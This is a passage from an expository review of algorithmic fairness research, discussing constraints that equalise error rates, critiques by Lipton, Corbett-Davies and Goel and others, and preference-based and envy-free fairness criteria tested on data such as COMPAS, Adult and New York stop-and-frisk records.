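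### Tests on artificial data and on COMPAS

In tests on artificial data, the effect of the constraints depended on the pattern of errors. In one setting, Zafar and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with two features each and made one group harder to classify. Ordinary logistic regression was 80 percent accurate, with false positive rates of 33 and 8 percent for the two groups and false negative rates of 26 and 12 percent. Constraining only the false negative rates cut that gap from 14 points to 4 but widened the false positive gap from 25 points to 55. Constraining both reduced the gaps to 1 and 6 points, and accuracy fell to 69 percent.

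In the journal article's repeat of this setting, the classifier with both constraints had false positive rates of 80 and 85 percent and false negative rates of 2 and 1 percent. The rates were nearly equal across groups because the classifier put almost everyone in the positive class. Its accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

If one group has more false positives and the other more false negatives, closing one gap tends to close the other. COMPAS is such a case. ProPublica had collected records of people screened with the tool in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and found out who reoffended within two years. Zafar and colleagues used the 5,278 who were Black or white. They trained their own logistic regression on age, sex, race, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, rather than testing the COMPAS scores.

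Without constraints, the classifier was 66.8 percent accurate. Its false positive rate was 35 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 31 and 61 percent, respectively. The authors then constrained both rates and compared the result with the group-specific thresholds of Moritz Hardt and colleagues and with a simple baseline, which retrains the classifier with growing penalties on errors in the worse-off group. The table also includes the 2019 results, which use the corrected covariance. Gaps are the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

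| Method | Accuracy, 2017 | False positive gap | False negative gap | Accuracy, 2019 | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 | −30 | 66.4% | 18 | −29 |
| Covariance constraints | 66.1% | 3 | −11 | 65.4% | −2 | −3 |
| Simple baseline | 66.0% | 1 | −9 | 61.5% | −19 | 13 |
| Hardt and colleagues | 64.5% | −1 | −1 | 63.2% | 2 | 1 |

In 2017 the covariance method did no better than the baseline, which left slightly smaller gaps at almost the same accuracy. The authors attributed the remaining gaps to the small training set of 2,639 people. The different base rates are another likely cause, since both gaps have the sign that the formula above predicts, though any partial correction would also leave gaps with those signs. The 2019 results are much better, but the authors had also raised the training share from 50 to 70 percent of the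 data, so one can't attribute all of the improvement to the new formula. The baseline had also become unstable by then.

Hardt's method comes closest to equal error rates in both years but loses some accuracy. Each threshold gives a group a particular pair of false positive and false negative rates, and the pairs available to one group are usually not available to the other. To make both rates match, the method has to make some decisions at random, which gives the group that is easier to predict more errors than necessary.

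### Whether to hide group membership

Unlike Hardt's method, the covariance constraints can work without the sensitive attribute at decision time, which Zafar and colleagues again recommend for legal and privacy reasons. But their COMPAS test used race as an input, so they never tried to avoid disparate treatment and disparate mistreatment together on real data. In two of the three artificial settings, hiding the attribute lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

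The journal article adds a test on records of New York police stops from 2012. Zafar and colleagues kept 5,832 stops, in half of which police had found a weapon. With race as an input and both constraints, accuracy was 72.6 percent and both gaps were 7 points. Without race, the gaps were 5 and 4 points, but accuracy was only 64.2 percent. Leaving out race lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, a sizable drop given that unconstrained logistic regression scores 75.1 percent.

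Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to the whole strategy. A classifier that doesn't take sex as an input can help women only by favouring features that women tend to have. If the other features reveal sex completely, a flexible enough classifier can infer it and still treat the sexes differently. If they reveal it only partly, the classifier favours people who resemble the typical woman.

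They demonstrate this with invented hiring data in which employers had cared only about work experience. On average, women had less experience and longer hair. A classifier trained with the covariance constraint from the AISTATS paper hired men and women at nearly equal rates by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old process would have hired, and accepted long-haired men with too little experience.

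Something similar to the hair-length example happened with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Lipton and colleagues turned a quarter of the women's admissions into rejections to simulate past bias. The constraint then changed 43 predictions from admit to reject, and five of those applicants were women whose other features looked typically male. The constraint could not raise the women's admission rate above 77.6 percent of the men's. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, and about 100 percent when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one more point.

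On five public datasets, too, separate thresholds mostly produced more equal rates at the same accuracy. One of those comparisons seems to understate how well the constraint works. On census income data, the ratio was 29 percent with the constraint and 31 percent without it. But both the constraint's inventors and Lohaus and colleagues got nearly equal rates from linear classifiers on the Adult data, which come from the same source.

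All these experiments concern acceptance rates, and the evidence for error rates is only theoretical. Lipton and colleagues show that separate thresholds are also the most accurate way to equalise false positive rates if everyone's true probabilities are known. They add that their results don't directly apply to equality of opportunity, a criterion from Hardt that concerns errors among qualified people. The mechanism should still carry over, since a classifier without the attribute can shift either group's errors only through correlated features.

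André Cruz and Moritz Hardt later found that earlier interventions never beat a good classifier with separate thresholds, which supports the same conclusion. The 2019 COMPAS results are a small exception, since the covariance constraints were 2 points more accurate than Hardt's method at similar gaps. Separate thresholds are the better default when an institution knows people's group and may lawfully use it, though this doesn't affect the privacy argument. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the law may allow separate thresholds more often than computer scientists think.

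### Whether error rates should be equal at all

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates as a goal. They would have a court estimate each defendant's risk as accurately as possible and detain everyone above a single threshold. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. Suppose the threshold is 25 percent. In one group, 50 people have a 40 percent risk of reoffending and 50 have a 10 percent risk. In another, 20 people have the higher risk and 80 the lower. The court detains the higher-risk people in both groups. Of those who would not have reoffended, it detains 30 of 75 in the first group and 12 of 84 in the second, so the false positive rates are 40 and 14 percent.

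Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates average over people far from the threshold, while discrimination happens at the threshold. On the Broward County data, with a 25 percent threshold for the risk of violent crime, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print the two numbers in reverse, but their account of who is harmed fits only this order.) White defendants would face too strict a standard, and Black communities would bear more crime, because most violent crime happens within communities.

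Corbett-Davies and Goel also answer Hardt and colleagues, who hoped that requiring equal error rates would push designers to collect better data on the group with more errors. Designers can also equalize the rates by using worse data. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal once those estimates were barely better than random. In a 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extend the criticism to most formal definitions of fairness. They find that these definitions typically lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative on every goal at stake.

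The best reply is to give up the claim that fairness consists of equal error rates. Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, though not unfairness in itself. Accurate scores help a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* treats fairness as mainly a question of what to do. A court that jails many harmless members of one group and few of another has something to explain, even if its risk estimates are correct.

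The single threshold also rests on assumptions that Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge may fail. It assumes that the risk estimates are accurate for both groups, which arrest data make doubtful, and that a wrongful detention does equal harm whoever suffers it. If detention does more damage in Black communities, Corbett-Davies and Goel's own reasoning could justify a higher threshold for Black defendants. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of bias measure departures from what is best for the decision maker, such as a lender's profit, and overlook the welfare of the people affected.

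The two sides agree that more accurate algorithms would help. Hellman expects them to reduce the unfairness, and *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, greater accuracy also means less infra-marginality. A large gap in error rates is therefore a good reason to look for better data and question the labels before adding a constraint to close the gap.

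## Preference-based fairness, NeurIPS 2017: what each group would choose

Zafar and colleagues open the preference paper with an invented example in which a classifier has two features, one that predicts well for women and one that predicts well for men. The most accurate shared classifier rejects all the men. A shared classifier with equal acceptance rates has to reject women who belong in the accepted class, which lowers accuracy a lot. With a separate classifier for each sex, both groups get more favourable decisions than under equal rates, and accuracy is higher than with either shared classifier. Zafar and colleagues see little reason to insist on equality if both groups would choose the separate classifiers.

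### Group benefit and the two conditions

Group benefit, written B, is the fraction of a group that receives the favourable decision, such as a loan. It can also be restricted to people with a certain true label, such as the fraction of defendants who get bail among those who would not reoffend. In that case, equal benefits mean equal error rates, so the definition covers the criteria of both earlier papers.

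Let θ₀ and θ₁ be group-conditional classifiers, one for each group. They offer preferred treatment if neither group would gain by switching:

B₀(θ₀) ≥ B₀(θ₁) and B₁(θ₁) ≥ B₁(θ₀)

Now let θₚ be a classifier that equalises benefits. The pair offers preferred impact over θₚ if neither group would gain by going back to it:

B₀(θ₀) ≥ B₀(θₚ) and B₁(θ₁) ≥ B₁(θₚ)

Suppose a bank's classifiers would accept these shares of applicants:

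| | Women's classifier | Men's classifier | Equal-rates classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Men | 30% | 50% | 40% |

The women prefer their own classifier to the men's (60 percent against 45), and the men prefer theirs (50 percent against 30), so the bank offers preferred treatment. Both groups also do better than 40 percent, so the bank offers preferred impact too.

Each condition relaxes a form of equality. If everyone shares one classifier, θ₀ and θ₁ are the same, so the inequalities for preferred treatment hold automatically, even for the earlier classifier that favoured unbroken careers and accepted men at twice the rate of women. Likewise, a classifier with equal benefits always satisfies preferred impact when compared with itself. Since each condition permits every classifier that the corresponding equality permits, the best achievable accuracy can't be lower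 than under that equality, at least in theory.

Preferred treatment adapts envy-freeness, a standard from the economics of fair division under which nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Preferred impact comes from John Nash's bargaining problem, in which two parties divide a surplus and each falls back on a fixed allocation if they can't agree. Here the fallback is the equal-benefit classifier. Nash singles out one division of the surplus, whereas Zafar and colleagues choose the most accurate classifier that gives every group at least its fallback benefit, so one group may get all the gains.

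Whether a classifier offers preferred impact also depends heavily on the fallback it is compared with. A fallback that rejects everybody equalises benefits at zero, so every other classifier offers preferred impact over it. If the fallback accepts everybody, a classifier must also accept everybody to offer preferred impact.

### Training on sums of positive scores

Counts of accepted people are as hard to optimise here as in the earlier papers. Zafar and colleagues replace each count with a sum of max(0, score), which ignores rejected people and adds up the scores of accepted ones. With s₀ and s₁ for the scores that the two classifiers give, group 0's condition for preferred treatment becomes

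Σ max(0, s₀(x)) ≥ Σ max(0, s₁(x)), summed over the members of group 0

Group 1 has a matching condition. For preferred impact, the right-hand side uses the scores from the equal-benefit classifier, which are fixed in advance. The function max(0, score) is convex in the weights, but requiring one convex sum to be at least as large as another doesn't give a convex set. Training is therefore a convex-concave program again, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

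The sum equals the number of people accepted times their average score, so it can rank two classifiers wrongly. Suppose the women's classifier accepts 2 of 10 women, each with a score of 6, and the men's classifier would accept 8 of them, each with a score of 1. The sums are 12 and 8, so the constraint holds, even though the men's classifier would give the women four times as many favourable decisions.

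Preferred impact has another weakness. Like the covariance, the sum scales with the weights, but here the other side of the inequality is fixed. Any classifier that accepts at least one member of the group can therefore pass if its weights are large enough, and only the training loss and the penalty on large weights discourage this. Preferred treatment is less vulnerable to this because larger weights in one group's classifier also make that classifier look more attractive to the other group.

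### Results on artificial data

Zafar and colleagues generated 20,000 people with two features each, whose group membership correlated with their labels. They used logistic regression again and split the data for training and testing as in the covariance paper. Separate, unconstrained classifiers for each group were 87 percent accurate and accepted 16 percent of group 0 and 85 percent of group 1. Group 0 would have done slightly better with group 1's classifier, which would have accepted 20 percent of them.

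A small shift in the boundaries was enough to remove that envy. Under preferred treatment, accuracy was still 87 percent. Group 0's benefit was 20 percent with its own classifier and 17 percent with group 1's, while group 1's benefit was 84 percent with its own classifier and 83 percent with group 0's. The groups' benefits still differed by 64 points, so preferred treatment did very little to reduce disparate impact.

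The authors used their covariance constraint to train a shared classifier with equal rates, but it was only 57 percent accurate. It accepted people in group 0 whose true label was negative and rejected people in group 1 whose true label was positive. The preferred-impact classifiers made only the first kind of error and were 76 percent accurate. However, they violated preferred treatment, because they accepted 86 percent of group 1 when group 0's classifier would have accepted 96 percent. Requiring both preferred impact and preferred treatment removed this violation at about the same accuracy.

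A test with curved boundaries gave similar results. Accuracy was 96 percent without constraints, 61 percent with equal rates, 93 percent under preferred treatment and 84 percent under preferred impact.

None of the five classifiers in these comparisons combined equal acceptance rates with separate rules for each group, so the experiments can't show how much accuracy came from giving up equal rates and how much from letting the classifier use group membership.

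### COMPAS, Adult and stop-and-frisk

On each of three real datasets, when groups had separate classifiers trained without constraints, at least one group would have preferred another group's classifier. Adding the preferred treatment constraint fixed this and barely reduced accuracy, but the resulting classifiers didn't satisfy preferred impact. Classifiers trained for preferred impact were more accurate than those trained for equal rates on all three datasets, though only modestly so on COMPAS and Adult.

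Requiring both conditions gave better accuracy than equal rates on COMPAS and on the police data but slightly worse accuracy on Adult. The lower accuracy on Adult doesn't follow from the definitions, because using the equal-rates classifier for both groups satisfies both conditions and the proxy constraints. Zafar and colleagues suspect that splitting the data left each classifier with too few examples, but that seems doubtful because Adult is by far the largest of the three datasets and its 14,695 women outnumber all the people in COMPAS. The solver may instead have stopped at a poor solution.

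The word "satisfied" is also approximate here. When choosing the penalties on large weights, the authors accepted a group's benefit if it was within 10 percent of the required value and no more than 3 points away, because stricter limits sometimes produced erratic results. Three points is not negligible when the envy in the first artificial dataset was only 4 points.

The police data are the same 2012 records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme that the 2019 journal article used. The favourable decision is to predict that someone has no weapon. Police found no weapon in 97 percent of the 84,869 stops, so a classifier could be 97 percent accurate by predicting that nobody had one. To avoid this, Zafar and colleagues kept all 2,916 stops that turned up a weapon and an equal number that didn't.

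This balancing greatly changed the difference between the groups:

| Stops without a weapon | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stops | 97% | 85% | 88% |
| Balanced data | 57% | 17% | 29% |

A perfectly accurate classifier would satisfy the 80%-rule on the full records and fail it badly on the balanced ones. Requiring equal rates greatly reduces accuracy when the true rates are so far apart. Preferred impact had its largest advantage on the balanced records, so some of that advantage comes from the balancing.

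The direction of the gap is also unusual, since an accurate classifier favours Black pedestrians. The records cover only people whom officers chose to stop, and the gap may exist because officers stopped Black pedestrians on weaker evidence.

### What a group's preference can hide

A group "prefers" whichever classifier accepts more of its members, though some members may do better under the other one. In the bank example, the women's classifier accepts 60 of 100 women and the men's would accept 45, but those 45 may include women whom the women's classifier rejects. If there are 20 such women, each would get a loan by applying as a man. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may disagree with their group, and leave individual preferences to future work.

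Those 20 women also have the complaint that disparate treatment law recognises. The authors argue that preferred treatment avoids the charge of reverse discrimination because no group would be better off switching classifiers. This answers a complaint from the group, but not one from any of the 20 women. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017), which also trains a classifier for each group, explicitly leaves open whether such classifiers should be used.

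People may not want more favourable decisions, either. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, point out that there may be no single outcome that everyone considers beneficial. This objection applies particularly to preferred impact, which can raise a group's benefit by approving people whose true label is negative. In lending, these are people who will default, and a loan may leave them worse off. Gajane and Pechenizkiy also cite an argument that freedom from envy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

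Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah show in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* that classifiers can satisfy preferred treatment and still be plainly unfair. Suppose two groups are equally deserving. The classifier for group 0 rejects everyone. The classifier for group 1 accepts all of group 1, but it recognises members of group 0 from their other features and would reject them. Group 0 would gain nothing by switching to group 1's classifier, so there is no envy.

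Hossain and colleagues close the loophole by comparing outcomes instead of classifiers. They call a group envy-free if its members, on average, like their own outcomes at least as much as those the other group actually received. An auditor who knows what people want can check this without access to the classifiers. But they also prove that when everyone wants the same one of two outcomes, both groups are envy-free if and only if their acceptance rates are equal. For loans and bail, closing the loophole therefore brings back the condition that the preference paper was meant to relax.

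Their definition is more useful where tastes differ. In simulated advertising with five adverts and four groups, penalising envy during training reduced it by roughly half or more compared with ordinary training, but made the results worse for the advertiser.

### Preferring the more accurate classifier

A patient usually wants a correct diagnosis, whether the news is good or bad. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, therefore assume that each group prefers the classifier that makes fewer errors on its members. Their rationality condition requires a group's classifier to be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled classifier that ignores group membership. Their version of envy-freeness requires it to be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's classifier. They recommend this approach for fields such as medicine, and consider equality appropriate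 for hiring and sentencing.

In one of the paper's examples, the same features predict opposite outcomes for two groups of about 600 people each. Separate classifiers have an error rate of 33 percent in both groups. A single classifier trained on both groups fits the slightly larger one and misclassifies two thirds of the other. Requiring that classifier to be equally accurate for both groups gives an error rate of 50 percent in each.

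With accuracy as the measure, a group's own classifier satisfies both conditions on the training data if it makes the fewest possible errors there. Ustun and colleagues minimise the number of errors directly with integer programming, which is slow in the worst case but often took only minutes in their experiments. To protect small groups from classifiers that fit their few examples too closely, the procedure builds candidate trees that split people by sex, age and other attributes, then discards any tree that significantly violates a group's preferences on held-out data.

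They tested this on five datasets about income, sleep apnoea, lung cancer and two kinds of reoffending. Their method had no statistically significant violations on test data. The 2017 training method had four when it split people by one attribute and seven when it used all of them. Some of these violations occurred even on the training data. The 2017 method was designed around favourable decisions, while this test is based on errors, so the comparison slightly disadvantages it. But the same tree procedure with ordinary logistic regression had five violations, which suggests that their method did better because it minimises errors directly.

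Avoiding harm doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. On the income data, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew by 1.9 points. Separate classifiers may also bring no benefit if the data are lopsided. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that on a set of skin-lesion images, separate classifiers did not beat the shared model, whether the groups were defined by sex or by age, so the no-harm rule defaulted to the shared model.

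### Preferences of individuals

Balcan, Dick and colleagues, in *Envy-Free Classification*, object to all group notions of fairness because a classifier that satisfies them can still be patently unfair to individuals. They require instead that no person prefer anyone else's outcome, and they apply this to cases with many possible outcomes, such as credit card adverts. Bob may see a card with a worse interest rate than Alice's if its rewards suit him better. Their main result is about how large a sample of people must be for a classifier that is envy-free on the sample to be nearly so for everyone. In general the required size grows exponentially with the number of features, but a fairly small sample is enough if the classifier mixes a few rules from a simple family.

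Envy-freeness can also be too demanding. In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) imagine a university careers fair where a strong student gets an interview with a popular employer and a much weaker one gets none. The weaker student envies the stronger one but has hardly been discriminated against. Individual fairness, an older standard, requires similar treatment only for similarly qualified people. However, it would stop the university from sending three equally good students to three different employers, even if each got their first choice.

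The proposed compromise combines the two. For every pair of people i and j, i must like their actual treatment at least as much as some alternative that is as close to j's treatment as the similarity between i and j requires. Kim and colleagues prove that, for two broad classes of preferences, the permitted solutions form a convex set, so a solver can find the best one. This is an advantage over the 2017 method, but the compromise requires a measure of similarity and everybody's preferences as inputs.

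With loans or bail, both individual versions lose their appeal. Balcan and colleagues note that envy-freeness would give everyone the same chance of the good outcome. The compromise becomes ordinary individual fairness. If i's chance may be at most 10 percentage points below j's, and j's at most 10 below i's, the two chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

### Learning the groups

All the group methods above require data on each person's group. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) drop this requirement in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*. They train a neural network that sorts people into groups by their other features, together with a logistic regression for each group. Training rewards each classifier for accuracy on its own group and errors on the others, so that each group prefers its own classifier. They keep the two accuracy conditions from Ustun and colleagues but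 apply them to the learned groups.

The table gives average test accuracy with two groups, for four of their five datasets.

| Dataset | One shared classifier | Split by race, sex or age | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| German credit | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

The learned groups did best, and splitting people by a sensitive attribute did worse than not splitting them at all, though on COMPAS the differences are within the variation between runs. Cai and colleagues also report no violations on three datasets and say that other algorithms fail to meet this standard. But their comparison leaves out the version of the tree method that minimises errors directly, which also had no violations in the 2019 tests.

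A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers groups that the algorithm itself forms. On the COMPAS data, one learned group contained more non-white men under 45 and the other more non-white women between 25 and 45, but both were mixed. The classifiers could satisfy both conditions for these groups and still be less accurate for Black defendants than a shared classifier would be. An auditor would need race labels to check this, and the method does not use them.
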